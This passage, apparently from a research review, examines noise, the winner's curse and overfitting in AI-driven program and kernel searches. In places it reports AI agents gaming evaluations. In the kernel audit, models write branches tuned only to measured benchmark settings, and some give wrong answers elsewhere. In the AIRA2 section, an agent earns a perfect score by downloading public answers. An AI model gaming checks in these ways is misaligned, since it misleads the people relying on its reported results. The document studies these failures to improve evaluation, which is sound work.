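The number of reruns depends on the ratio of the noise to the gain. With n runs of each program, the difference between their averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). To detect a true gain d with 80% probability, while keeping the usual 5% false-alarm rate, each program needs

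n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/d² ≈ 15.7 × s²/d²

For a gain of one percentage point:

| Noise of one run, s | Runs of each program, one finalist | Runs of each program, ten finalists |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 4 | 7 |
| 1 point | 16 | 27 |
| 2 points | 63 | 107 |
| 4 points | 252 | 427 |

The last column divides the 5% false-alarm rate among ten finalists, because testing more of them makes it more likely that one passes by luck. The smallest entries are slightly optimistic because a noise level estimated from four runs is uncertain.

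At a noise of 2 points, confirming one finalist takes 126 runs across both programs. At five minutes each, those runs take ten and a half hours, longer than the overnight search of about 100 runs that found the finalist. At the noise level of Zanolini and Le's renamed-variable runs, confirming a gain of 0.01 bits per byte, about 1% of the baseline score that *AutoScientists* started from, takes 42 runs of each script. However, their Mac completed only about 20 optimizer steps in five minutes, and scores may vary less on faster hardware.

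Researchers who measure the noise often find they need more runs than planned. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a test with eight seeds per task in which seed noise accounted for almost all the spread between tasks, and the next test used 48. Timings are noisy too. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) reran the supposedly faster reference programs in code-speed benchmarks 30 times, and about 94% were not significantly faster than the ordinary solutions. In some cases, the reference program and the ordinary solution had identical code.

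The new seeds should vary everything that would vary in use. When Zanolini and Le changed only the random starting weights, the standard deviation over twenty runs was 0.014, and when they varied the order of the data it was 0.0185. The samples were too small to establish that the two standard deviations differ.

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a research agent that measures seed noise before counting any improvement as real and reruns its reported best on new seeds. It then returns each changed setting to its default, one at a time, to find out which changes produce the gain. This step takes at least one more run per setting, but it can remove edits that were accepted by luck and stayed in the winning program because later edits succeeded.

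A confidence interval is useful only if it comes from the new runs, because an interval around the winning search score is centred too high. In the example of 100 worthless edits, the best score would give an interval of about 5.0 ± 3.9 points, which excludes the true value of zero. For AIME, Gideoni and colleagues recommend reporting 95% intervals from at least ten attempts at each question. That leaves more than 1 point of noise, so two scaffolds a point apart would still be hard to rank.

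### Evaluation in stages

Scoring every candidate many times wastes most of the runs on candidates with no chance of being picked. Gideoni and colleagues propose a cascade that screens all the candidates with little compute, then evaluates the top fifth more times.

Running each of 50 scaffolds through the AIME questions three times takes 150 passes, and ten more passes for each of the best ten bring the total to 250. Scoring all 50 scaffolds ten times would take 500, so the cascade needs half as many passes, but still two thirds more than the usual three per scaffold. The difference matters because an ordinary evaluation of a scaffold costs $1 to $10. The cascade can also discard a good scaffold that scored poorly in the first stage, and this becomes more likely as the screening gets noisier or the cut gets stricter.

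The top score from the second stage is also the best of several noisy scores. With ten equal finalists and a noise of 1.2 points, it would still be about 1.9 points too high. An unbiased score for the final scaffold therefore requires a new set of runs of that program alone.

A cascade improved best-of-N sampling on AIME. The scaffold found with the cascade beat every scaffold found without it. On the 2025 questions, it did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers, which takes only a few lines of code.

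### Comparing whole distributions

The average can mislead when one program's scores vary widely. Gideoni and colleagues imagine a steady scaffold that always scores 20% and a variable one that scores 12% nine times in ten and 100% otherwise. The variable scaffold has the higher average, 20.8%, but scores lower than the steady one nine times in ten.

The probability of improvement, written P(A > B), is the chance that one run of A scores higher than one run of B. With N scores from each, it is estimated as

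P(A > B) = (1/N) × Σ S(aᵢ, bᵢ)

where S is 1 if A's score is higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. In the example, the steady scaffold has a probability of improvement of 0.9 over the erratic one.

A search has to choose among many candidates, so Gideoni and colleagues extend the measure to a probability of dominance, the chance that one run of a candidate beats one run of every rival, with ties shared among the top scorers. Calculating it exactly means going through every combination of scores. Ten scaffolds with ten scores each have ten billion combinations, so in practice a computer samples them at random. If M candidates are equally good, each has a probability of 1/M, so 10% is unremarkable for a scaffold among ten candidates but impressive among fifty.

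The two measures need no more runs than an average does, but they don't remove the winner's curse from scores the search has already used to make its choice. They also ignore the size of a win. A user who can run the erratic scaffold many times and recognise a correct answer would prefer it, despite its 0.1 probability of improvement.

### Counting the tries

Finance has a correction that takes the number of attempts into account. A backtest runs a trading rule on past prices, and a researcher who tries enough rules will find one that would have made money by chance. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for this in the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average excess return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. They compare the best ratio found with the one that luck alone would be expected to produce after N trials, and they also allow for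 returns that don't follow a normal distribution. The benchmark for luck is approximately

σ × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

where σ is the spread of the ratios across trials, γ ≈ 0.577 and e ≈ 2.718. For N = 100 this gives 2.53σ, close to the exact 2.51σ.

The same benchmark works for a program search. After 100 candidates with a noise of 2 points, a gain of less than 5 points over a well-measured baseline is no larger than expected from luck alone. N has to include discarded candidates and any abandoned searches on the same problem. Near-duplicate programs count in full because each run has new noise, whereas similar trading rules count as fewer than N independent trials because they run on the same price history. A complete log is enough to make the correction, but the correction can only cast doubt on a gain. Measuring the gain still takes new runs.

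Picking the best of several whole searches also inflates the score. Yang and colleagues' main table gives the best of five runs, which on average lies about 1.16 standard deviations above a typical run. *Evolution or Illusion?* includes a task on which the strategy that looked worst with one seed was best with forty.

### Stricter rules inside the loop

The remedies so far apply mainly after the search, but a search loop can also be set up to require stronger evidence before accepting each edit. *AutoScientists* accepted an edit whose gain was within the measured noise only if the gain recurred on a second seed, so only promising edits needed an extra run. A worthless edit with a 10% chance of beating the incumbent's stored score once has a 1% chance of beating it twice.

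*SAGE* (2026) names the optimizer's curse as the problem and tests whether an edit's wins and losses on individual items could be chance. An edit that fixes five items and breaks none has the same net gain as one that fixes 25 and breaks 20. If the edits did nothing, a result at least as good as the first would turn up about 3% of the time, and one at least as good as the second about 28% of the time.

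Statistical acceptance rules can prevent many pointless changes. *PACE* (2026) ran small agents that modify themselves, and the keep-if-better rule accepted 13 to 21 modifications per run. A later audit without sampling noise found that 72% to 100% of these acceptances were false. Every statistical rule in the comparison accepted fewer than one modification per run. On the weakest agent, keep-if-better also reduced held-out accuracy by about 5 points, but Hu and Tang did not find a comparable loss in their pre-registered runs.

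A stricter acceptance rule also rejects more real improvements. *ScienceClaw* (2026) calculates this tradeoff for a rule that requires two validation episodes to improve instead of accepting any net gain. If an edit does nothing and each episode has a 10% chance of improving and a 10% chance of getting worse, the stricter rule reduces false acceptances from 17% to 1%. But for an edit that has a 50% chance of improving each episode and a 10% chance of making it worse, the rule also reduces the acceptance rate from 65% to 25%.

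Zanolini and Le's stricter check has the same weakness. It required three runs of each version and a margin of 0.031 bits per byte, and it rejected the edit that renamed a variable in all six trials. At their noise level, it would accept a useless edit about 1% of the time, but it would accept a real gain of 0.015 only about 12% of the time, compared with 74% for the one-run check.

Hu and Tang tested stricter rules for accepting rewrites over complete searches and found no benefit. With 16 items for scoring, choosing a rewrite on half of them and confirming it on the other half left the final instruction 1.6 points worse than keeping any rewrite that scored better, a difference within the noise. A standard significance test lost 7 and 12 points of real gain in two settings where improvements were available. Scoring the first and final instructions on 64 new items was more useful for reporting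 progress. It took a tenth as much scoring as the search's candidates did, removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error was still as large as a typical gain, and Hu and Tang estimate that reliably measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

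## Reusing the same evaluation set throughout a search

A score on test data is a fair estimate of a program's quality if the program was written without information about that data. In a program search, only the starting program is sure to meet this condition. The language model writes later programs using the scores of earlier ones, and those scores depend on the particular instances in the search set. After many rounds, the current program may perform better on those instances than on new ones, even if none of them ever appeared in the model's input.

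Statisticians call this adaptive reuse of data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain why the usual corrections for testing many hypotheses don't cover it. Those corrections apply to hypotheses fixed before anyone looks at the data, but a search uses earlier scores to choose which programs to test next. A correction for the 100 programs in a log therefore leaves out the programs that the search would have tried if the early scores had been different.

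### What a series of scores can give away

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) show how much information scores alone can carry. Their setting is Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions. Contestants submit predicted labels for a test set, and a public leaderboard shows each submission's score on one part of it. Kaggle keeps the scores on the other part private until the end and uses them to pick the winners. Suppose the labels are yes or no, and a contestant who knows nothing about the problem does the following.

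1. Submit 1,000 lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the roughly 500 lists that scored above 50% on the public leaderboard.
3. Submit one more list, which gives each item the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

Blum and Hardt's simulation used 4,000 public labels. With that many, the luckiest of the random lists would get about 52.6% right. The final list would get about 61% right, because each kept list agrees with the public labels slightly more often than chance and the vote adds up these small advantages. The final list would still get about 50% of the private labels right, but re-validating it on the public labels would not reveal this.

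For k submissions and n labels, the final list's false advantage grows in proportion to √(k/n), while that of the highest-scoring single list grows only as √(ln k / n). A search can accumulate chance advantages in a similar way if it keeps many small edits because each did slightly better on the same data, even though a language model asked to write a good program doesn't run this attack.

### A margin that holds for any search

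Giving the search less feedback from the evaluation set reduces the harm from reusing it. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) derives a safe margin for searches like the (1+1) loop, in which each round must reveal at least one bit of information, namely whether the evaluator kept the new candidate. The proof counts the programs that the search could write.

1. Fix the language model's random choices in advance, so that its next program depends only on the feedback so far. It can write one program before any feedback, two different ones after one bit, four after two bits, and so on. Over k one-bit rounds that makes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1 programs, or 2^k with the starting program. Gallego allows for 2^(k+1), which also covers longer messages. The search set determines which of these programs the search reaches, but not what they are.

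2. Take any one of them. If its score on each instance lies in a range of width B, and the search set is a random sample of N instances, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far luck can carry the average. The chance that the measured score exceeds the true score by more than r is at most e^(−2Nr²/B²).

3. Add up these chances. The probability that at least one of the programs has a score inflated by more than r is at most 2^(k+1) × e^(−2Nr²/B²).

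4. Set this equal to β, the error probability that the user will accept, and solve for r:

r = B√(((k+1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N))

With probability at least 1 − β, the final program's true score is at most r below its measured score, whatever strategy the search used.

Gallego applies this to a search with ten rounds, one bit per round, three evaluation instances and β = 0.05. The margin is about 1.33B, wider than the range of possible scores, so the search score provides no guarantee. Reducing the margin to 0.1B takes about 530 instances. The margin is this wide mostly because there are only three instances. Even a single program written without feedback would have a margin of 0.71B on three instances, and would need about 150 for a margin of 0.1B. The ten bits of feedback increase the number of instances needed by a factor of about three and a half.

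The number of instances needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of bits of feedback. An overnight search with 100 one-bit rounds needs about 3,650 instances for the same margin. Most searches return far more than one bit per round. Gallego's own test program reported a 64-bit number for each of three configurations in each of ten rounds, or 1,920 bits in all. That raises the requirement from 530 instances to about 67,000.

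The margin is already the smallest possible, up to a constant factor, if programs can tell the evaluation instances apart. Suppose instances come in two types that are equally common in use, but the search set happens to contain 60 of the first type and 40 of the second. A program that does one point better than the starting program on the first type and one point worse on the second is no improvement, but it scores 0.2 points higher on the search set. One bit of feedback is therefore enough to learn which type is over-represented. Gallego proves that a search can repeat this for many pairs of types and combine the answers, which raises the measured score by an amount proportional to √(k/N) without changing the true score. In the paper's GPU-kernel searches, some winning programs did contain branches that recognised particular test configurations.

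The bound describes the worst case, so a margin of 1.33B gives no guarantee about the score, though the actual error may be smaller. The bound allows for chance errors in the scores of all 2^(k+1) programs without assuming any overlap between those errors. Real candidates resemble one another, so their scores tend to be too high or too low together. In one competition that Blum and Hardt studied, the best submissions mostly failed on the same items.

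The bound also assumes that the instances are a random sample of the cases the program will be used on, but benchmark authors often pick them by hand. It counts only the information in the evaluator's feedback, so it leaves out any test data that the model memorized during training or found online.

### Two procedures for rationing feedback

Dwork and colleagues designed a procedure called Thresholdout, or the reusable holdout, for an analyst who can use a training set freely but must protect a holdout set. It works as follows for each candidate.

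1. Compute the candidate's average score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01 with some random noise added, return the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. Otherwise, return the holdout average with noise added and take one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

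Only candidates that score noticeably differently on the two sets use up the budget. The number of candidates the procedure can check therefore grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them overfit. The guarantee still requires a lot of data. For scores between 0 and 1, a noise scale of 0.01, a budget of 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, one of the sufficient conditions in Dwork and colleagues' proof requires 20,000 holdout examples.

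The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for leaderboards, reports only substantial improvements. The organiser chooses a step size, say 0.01. If a submission's loss is lower than the best so far by more than the step, the Ladder reports the new loss, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old best. If the best loss is 0.30, the Ladder returns 0.30 for a submission at 0.295 and 0.28 for one at 0.284. With losses between 0 and 1, only about 100 such improvements are possible, so even a very long series of submissions extracts little information. For k submissions and n test examples, the worst-case error grows with the cube root of (log k)/n, compared with √(k/n) for Kaggle's leaderboard under the attack with random guesses.

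A second version doesn't require anyone to choose a step size. It compares the new submission with the previous best on each test item and reports an improvement only if the average difference exceeds its standard error. Blum and Hardt used this version to rescore 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, and the rankings barely changed, so the protection did little harm there.

The Ladder has known weaknesses. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that leads to severe overfitting when the sample is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. Ten parallel searches that share what they learn are like one contestant with ten accounts.

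Autoresearch's rule for keeping edits resembles a Ladder with a step size of zero. The Autoresearch agent also sees the exact score of every edit, including those it discards, so it has none of the Ladder's protection against overfitting to the evaluation set.

### How much reuse hurts in practice

Because Kaggle separates public and private scores, researchers can measure how much reusing an evaluation set leads to overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If contestants had overfitted the public data, public scores would have kept rising while private ones stalled.

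Overfitting to the public test set was rare. In 33 of the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy, public and private scores rose together and stayed nearly equal. In the exception, the public and private data were not random halves of the same set. Among the top tenth of submissions, the two scores typically differed by less than one percentage point. The two competitions with larger differences at the top had little data. One had a public test set of 90 items, and the other drew its roughly 4,000 test items from only seven people. Gaps too large to be explained by chance were more common among the top submissions than among teams' first submissions, which suggests that some overfitting occurred but had little effect.

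Overfitting can still decide a close contest. *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark built from 75 past Kaggle competitions, found that submissions sometimes overfit the public scores, so it ranks AI agents on the private scores and takes its medal thresholds from the private leaderboard. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a competition on detecting the Higgs boson in which the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth on the private one. The team had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, which is close to what a program search does.

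Kaggle is an encouraging but imperfect precedent for program search, because its contestants face two restraints that a search loop lacks unless someone adds them. Contestants know that the private scores decide the prize, and Kaggle limits how often they can submit.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) ran the corresponding test on AI agents. Claude Opus agents edited training code for eight tasks, including image classification, language modelling and reward modelling, for up to several hundred rounds. After each round, the agent saw its validation score, but the validation examples were not in its workspace. On all eight tasks, scores on separate holdout data closely tracked the validation scores.

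The agents did not need exact scores. When Bertran and colleagues told them only whether each model beat the previous best, they matched or slightly exceeded their earlier holdout performance on every task. This one-bit Ladder also allows a tighter margin, because the history records only when improvements occurred. With 50 queries, about 14 million histories are possible up to a seventh improvement, which is equivalent to about 24 bits of feedback instead of 50. On 5,000 examples, the margin at that point is 4.7 percentage points, compared with 6.2 from Gallego's formula. A sharper inequality for classification tasks reduced the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points, and the observed gaps were between 0 and 1.9 points.

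A second experiment tested how much the agents' methods depended on details of the validation data. One agent summarised a successful method in at most 32 tokens, and a fresh agent had to rebuild it from the summary and the training data. For 38 of 41 improvements, the rebuilt model's validation score was no more than 5% below the original's. A summary that short can include choices such as the optimizer and batch size, but not facts about thousands of individual examples.

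The same agents overfitted when Bertran and colleagues changed the setup to encourage it. The researchers gave the agents the validation examples, told them to maximise validation accuracy at all costs and, in several tasks, shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score, often because the agent had trained on the validation data. Rebuilding from a summary, now of up to 128 tokens, failed for all 38 of these checkpoints and for only 6 of the other 64, so a failed rebuild can also be used to detect overfitting.

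These results suggest that heavy overfitting is unlikely when a search keeps its data hidden and uses thousands of evaluation examples. They don't show whether the same is true of searches that score programs on 30 questions or three input sizes, because the smallest validation sets in the main experiments had 5,000 examples.

### Overfitting or noise on MLE-bench

The most direct disagreement is about agents on MLE-bench. In July 2025, Toledo and colleagues found what they call systematic overfitting. In March 2026, a Meta group with many of the same members attributed the problem mainly to noisy evaluation.

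Toledo and colleagues ran agents for 24 hours on each of 22 competitions and counted how often they earned a medal. The agents used validation scores to guide their search and submitted the program with the highest one. The researchers calculated that choosing the final program by its test score instead would have raised the medal rate of agents running on DeepSeek R1 by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search policy.

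Another experiment used the test score to guide the whole search. This beat the ordinary procedure by 9.4 points for tree search, 12.4 for evolution, and 15 and 16.6 for two greedy agents. Using the test score only to pick the final program closed the entire gap for tree search and evolution, and more than 60% of it for the greedy agents. Most of the loss therefore came from submitting the wrong program, not from searching in the wrong direction. Submitting the top three programs by validation score and counting only the best one recovered about 10 points.

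They also cite the results of AIDE, one of the greedy agents, as evidence of overfitting. Its validation results kept improving over the 24 hours, while its test results levelled off and then fell slightly, which is the pattern overfitting would produce.

However, the 9 to 13 points overstate the effect of overfitting, because the winner's curse also inflates the oracle's test scores. Even if no program had overfitted, the oracle would beat the ordinary procedure unless the two scores ranked the programs identically.

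The validation scores were also hard to compare because each program had its own evaluation code, which typically split the training data into five parts and tested on each in turn. A program could score well because of an easy split or a bug in its evaluation code.

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) built a new agent to test this second explanation. Their procedure, hidden consistent evaluation, makes several changes.

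- It splits the labelled data once, with 80% for training, 10% as the search set and 10% as the selection set, and uses the same split for every candidate.
- It hides the labels of the search set and the selection set from the agent.
- It scores candidates in a separate container, so the agent sees a score but doesn't compute it.
- It picks the final program on the selection set.

The agent used Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and ran three times on each of 30 competitions. Its performance was measured by percentile rank, the percentage of other leaderboard entries it would have beaten, so the results don't translate directly into medal rates.

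| Evaluation | Percentile rank after 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden and consistent | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Reported by the agent itself | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Hambardzumyan and colleagues report the gain as 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, but the scores in their results table, shown here, imply 15.0 and 19.7. The gain is large either way, and only the agent with hidden evaluation kept improving after the first day.

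When they picked the final program on the search set, test results rose throughout the search, whereas overfitting to that set should have made them steadily worse. Picking on the unseen selection set made little difference, and an oracle that picked by test score was only about 4 percentile points better at 24 hours. They concluded that inconsistent evaluation had caused the earlier decline, but allowed that overfitting could become a problem with more compute.

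This is good evidence that overfitting to a fixed, hidden search set was not severe in these runs. It is weaker evidence about what went wrong in the earlier runs, because the new procedure changed several things at once. Hiding the labels and taking the scoring away from the agent both reduce noise and prevent some kinds of overfitting, so the 13 to 20 points could come from less noise or less overfitting.

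The comparison between seen and unseen data could also miss some overfitting. If all the late candidates descend from the same overfitted program, they may share its inflated score, and choosing among them using new data won't help. If the search is also making real progress, overfitting can slow the rise in test results without making them fall.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues could first check for overfitting without running new searches, because they scored every candidate on the search, selection and test sets. For each program that held first place during a run, they could compare its search score with its other two scores. If luck alone inflates the search scores, the gap should appear early and then grow slowly, because the highest of many noisy scores rises more slowly as candidates are added. A gap that keeps widening at a steady rate would point to overfitting.

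A cleaner experiment would hide the labels in every version of the search and vary only how the search chooses its scoring data. The experiment would need a task with enough labelled data for a fresh scoring set each round.

| Version | Data for scoring | If inconsistency is the problem | If reuse is the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The same set for every candidate | Does well | Falls behind in long searches |
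| Fresh, old score kept | A new set for each candidate, with the incumbent keeping its old score | Does worst | Avoids the decline, apart from added noise |
| Fresh, both rescored | A new set each round, for both the candidate and the incumbent | About as good as the fixed version | Does best |

The comparison between the first and third versions matters most because both score the two competing candidates on the same data, but only the first reuses it. Repeating the experiment with search sets of different sizes would show whether the size of the Kaggle datasets protected the agents in *AIRA2*, since reuse should do more harm when the set is smaller.

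Hiding labels also works only if the agent can't get them elsewhere. In a separate test on 20 research tasks, the same agent beat the best published result on 11, but a manual audit found problems with five of these. On a set of finance questions, the agent got a perfect score by downloading the public answers and looking them up.

Some systems keep their final test more strictly separate from the search. *SoL-Pi* (2026), which searches for ways to make coding agents use fewer tokens, runs held-out tests only after freezing a candidate. It rejects any candidate that fails and never feeds the results back into the search.

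### Day-long runs with hidden test scores

Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, tests newer models on 29 machine-learning research tasks for 24 hours each. The agents have no internet access. They can submit any number of times and see a validation score each time. Whenever a submission sets a new validation record, the benchmark also scores it on hidden test data, without telling the agent.

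The main measure is the average hidden-test score over the run, weighted by time:

AUARC = Σ rᵢΔtᵢ / T

Here rᵢ is the hidden-test score of the leading program during interval i, Δtᵢ is the length of that interval and T is the length of the run. An improvement counts more if the agent finds it early, and an update that raises the validation score but lowers the test score reduces the total.

Average hidden-test scores kept rising for the full 24 hours, unlike AIDE's test results in 2025. GPT-6 Astra led for about the first three hours, then Claude Fable 5.1 pulled ahead on average. Individual runs still had setbacks. For example, when Fable 5.1 worked on speeding up text generation on ordinary processors, its hidden-test score dropped at one point while its validation score was still improving.

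Bespoke Labs also reports the gap between each model's validation and hidden-test averages, as a fraction of the larger of the two, and warns that the gap alone doesn't prove overfitting. Harder hidden data would produce a gap from the first submission, so measuring how the gap changes as submissions accumulate would be more informative.

Models that submitted more often did not do better on the hidden tests. Across model averages, the correlation between the number of submissions and the hidden-test score was −0.26, a weak correlation based on only a handful of models. Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 sometimes compared several variants on their own validation data before submitting one. This saves official submissions and means the official validation set influences fewer of their decisions.

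Bespoke Labs got a result similar to that of the experiment with 32-token summaries. It condensed the lessons of earlier runs into one sentence and gave it to a model at the start of a short run of 200 turns. On 22 tasks, this hint raised Opus 5's average hidden-test score from 0.441 to 0.547, about 70% of the way to the 0.592 it reached in the full-length search. Muse Spark 1.3's average rose from 0.403 to 0.447, almost matching its full-length score of 0.449.

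## Programs that work only on the benchmark

The score on a hidden test can show that a gain has disappeared, but not, on its own, why. Four causes are common, and each leads to a different judgment of the program.

- The code recognises the benchmark's settings. It has a fast path for the input sizes or parameters that the evaluator measures, and a slow or broken path for everything else.
- The code handles every input in the same way, but its strategy suits the benchmark's data. A program that gives each processor an equal slice of the input range, for instance, does well only if the data are evenly spread.
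- The code exploits a flaw in the evaluator, so it earns the score without doing the job.
- The new setting has no room for improvement. If the starting program already reaches 97% of the speed that the hardware allows, no replacement can be more than about 3% faster.

When a program's gains disappear on a held-out task, a lack of room for improvement is the only explanation that doesn't count against the method, because no other program could have done better there either. Evaluator exploits are the hardest to catch with new data, since they keep working as long as the same flawed evaluator scores the programs.

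### Twenty-two kernel tasks, each with a hidden setting

In August 2026, Gallego, whose bound on score inflation appeared earlier, also published an audit of GPU-kernel searches that traced each failed gain to its cause. Of the 22 tasks, twelve come from cryptography and ten from scientific computing. *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) had introduced the scientific computing tasks in May. The kernels are written in Metal, Apple's language for graphics processors. Metal code is much rarer in training data than code for Nvidia's CUDA, so a model can't rely as heavily on remembered solutions.

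Each search was a (1+1) loop, usually with 10 to 15 rounds, and the model had the scoring formula from the start. The evaluator ran every new kernel on three measured settings, such as three grid sizes, and calculated its speed on each as a fraction of the hardware's maximum. The score was the geometric mean of the three fractions, or zero if any output was wrong. After the last round, the evaluator ran the final kernel on a fourth, hidden setting, which could be a new size, a new parameter or a new distribution of data.

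Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each attempted every task, and 65 searches finished. Gallego counted a search as a win if its final kernel was at least 5% faster than the starting kernel on the measured settings. In 37 of the 53 wins, the kernel was also at least 5% faster on the hidden setting, and in the other 16 it was not.

| Grade | What the audit found | Wins | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
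| A | The tuning favours the measured settings, and the rest of the code is correct but slow | 9 | Failed |
| B | The code for unmeasured settings gives wrong answers | 2 | Failed |
| C | The code has a branch for the hidden setting, which the task description had leaked | 4 | Passed |
| D | The strategy suits the measured data or sizes, without checking for them | 3 | Failed |
| Benign | The hidden setting had no room for improvement | 2 | Failed |
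| None | No problem flagged | 33 | Passed |

The 37 successes therefore include four kernels that passed because of a leak. A kernel could also pass after losing much of its speedup on the hidden setting. Opus 4.7's kernel for simulating gravity between many bodies was 2.83 times as fast as the starting kernel on the measured settings but only 1.24 times as fast on the hidden one. Its kernel for an elliptic-curve calculation kept its full speedup, running 2.70 times as fast on the measured settings and 2.71 times as fast on the hidden one.

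### What the failed kernels contained

The clearest case of code that checks for the benchmark's settings is a kernel for sumcheck, a step in some cryptographic proofs. The kernel multiplies *d* tables of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. All three measured settings had *d* = 2, while the hidden one had *d* = 3 and used a different number system. In the fourth round, Opus 4.7 added a branch that begins `if (d == 2u)` and needs only three multiplications per pair of entries. Opus 4.7 called this "the benchmark case" in its reply. Every other value of *d* went to a general loop, whose speed didn't affect the measured results.

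The kernel ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting kernel on the measured settings but only 0.90 times as fast on the hidden one. The hidden setting did leave room for improvement, since GPT-5.5's kernel for the same task ran 4.28 times as fast as the starting kernel there and 10.1 times as fast on the measured settings.

Grade B kernels fail more seriously. One task simulates random samples in *d* dimensions, and the measured settings were *d* = 8, 16 and 32. Opus 4.7 wrote a specialised version for each of these and used the 32-dimensional version for every other value. Its kernel was 10.6 times as fast on the measured settings but gave wrong samples at the hidden setting, *d* = 24. The kernels from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 gave correct samples at that setting and ran more than 17 times as fast as the starting kernel.

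A kernel's speed can depend on its settings even when the code has no visible branch that checks them. Carry-less multiplication is a form of binary arithmetic used in encryption, and Apple's graphics processors have no built-in instruction for it. Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared multiplication routine to look up values in a table of 16 entries. In the measured mode, the compiler puts three copies of the routine into each thread's code, and the new version ran 2.10 times as fast as the starting one. The hidden mode uses larger numbers and needs 15 copies, so the data no longer fit in the registers, the processor's fastest storage, and spill into slower memory. The kernel still produced correct output in this mode, but ran at 0.34 times the starting speed.

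Opus 4.7 never mentioned the hidden mode in ten rounds of reasoning. Gallego grades this case A, on the grounds that the tuning depended on how the code compiles in the measured mode. A second grader chose D, which fits the division above better because the kernel doesn't check which mode it is running in.

The clearest example of a strategy that suits the measured data is a kernel that sorts points on a curve into buckets and adds up the points in each one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's kernel gave each bucket to a single worker, which is efficient when every bucket gets about the same number of points. The measured data spread the points evenly, but the hidden data put about 38% of them into one bucket. One worker had to process that bucket alone, and the speedup fell from 6.87 to 1.02.

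Sometimes the measured results already show that a program may do worse on a held-out task. Opus 4.7's kernel for simulating a magnet was about 4% slower than the starting kernel on the two larger of its three measured grids. Its score, the geometric mean over all three, still rose by 13%, which implies a gain of more than 50% on the smallest grid. The hidden grid was between the two larger ones in size, and there the kernel ran at 0.94 times the starting speed.

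In the two benign cases, the hardware left too little room for improvement. Opus 4.7's kernel for simulating sound waves was 26% faster on the measured grids, with most of the gain on the smallest. On the hidden grid, the starting kernel and the new one both reached 97% of the hardware's maximum speed. Since Gallego required a 5% gain, no kernel could have passed. Evaluators can avoid this by measuring the starting program's speed on the hidden setting before the search and choosing another setting if it is close to the hardware's maximum.

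### When the description leaks the hidden setting

Three of the cryptography task descriptions included their hidden setting by mistake. One gave the modulus, the number at which the arithmetic wraps around, as "3329 or 8380417". The search measured only 3329. GPT-5.5 wrote separate fast code for each modulus, and its kernel passed the hidden test with a speedup of 4.08.

To test whether the leak had caused such branches, Gallego ran new searches on these three tasks with all three models, once with the original description and once with the hidden setting removed. Four of the nine kernels from the original descriptions contained a branch written for the leaked setting. None of these branches appeared when the setting was removed, and neither did values such as 8380417.

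The leak's effect on speed is less clear. Seven of nine kernels passed the hidden test with the leak, and eight of nine passed without it. On the modulus task, GPT-5.5's kernel fell from 2.31 times the starting speed to 0.68 when the leak was removed, and Gallego concludes that the leak had been hiding overfitting. But on the same task, Gemini 3.1 Pro's kernel rose from 0.54 to 2.17 and Opus 4.7's went from wrong answers to 2.29, although neither model had written a branch for the leaked modulus. With one search per combination, differences this large could come from chance variation in what the model wrote.

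A list of branches becomes a problem when the search tunes only the branches it measures. For a hashing task whose description listed three possible widths, Opus 4.7 instead wrote code for all three and tuned each equally. The gain on the hidden width was small, at 6%, but real.

### How firm the 30% is

The headline failure rate is 16 out of 53 wins, or 30%. If the wins were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 44%. The uncertainty is larger than that because three models shared each task. Each model ran one search per task, and all the searches ran on one chip, an Apple M1 Pro.

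Gallego reran three of Opus 4.7's searches. One genuine gain recurred in full. The sumcheck kernel again lost speed on the hidden setting, running at 0.89 times the starting speed, but through a different shortcut. Instead of branching on *d*, the model had sped up the arithmetic for the measured number system and left the other unchanged. The carry-less multiplication gain did not recur, and all ten new kernels were slower than the starting one.

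The grades are less certain than the count. A language model, Claude Fable 5, assigned them using a written rubric that required it to cite specific code, and Gallego reviewed the results. A second model graded 21 of the cases without access to the first grades and gave the same grade in 15. Most of the disagreements were over borderline cases, including two of the three D grades, where the second model attributed small slowdowns to noise.

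In *Metal-Sci*, two kernels for simulating heat were no faster than the starting kernel on the measured grids and ran at 0.86 and 0.82 times its speed on the hidden grid. Gallego plausibly attributes such results to timing noise. If that is right, hidden speeds of 0.94 or 0.97 are too close to 1 to establish a slowdown, but they don't show the gain that the search reported either. Timing noise of this size would not explain the wrong answers or the hidden speeds of 0.34 and 0.23.

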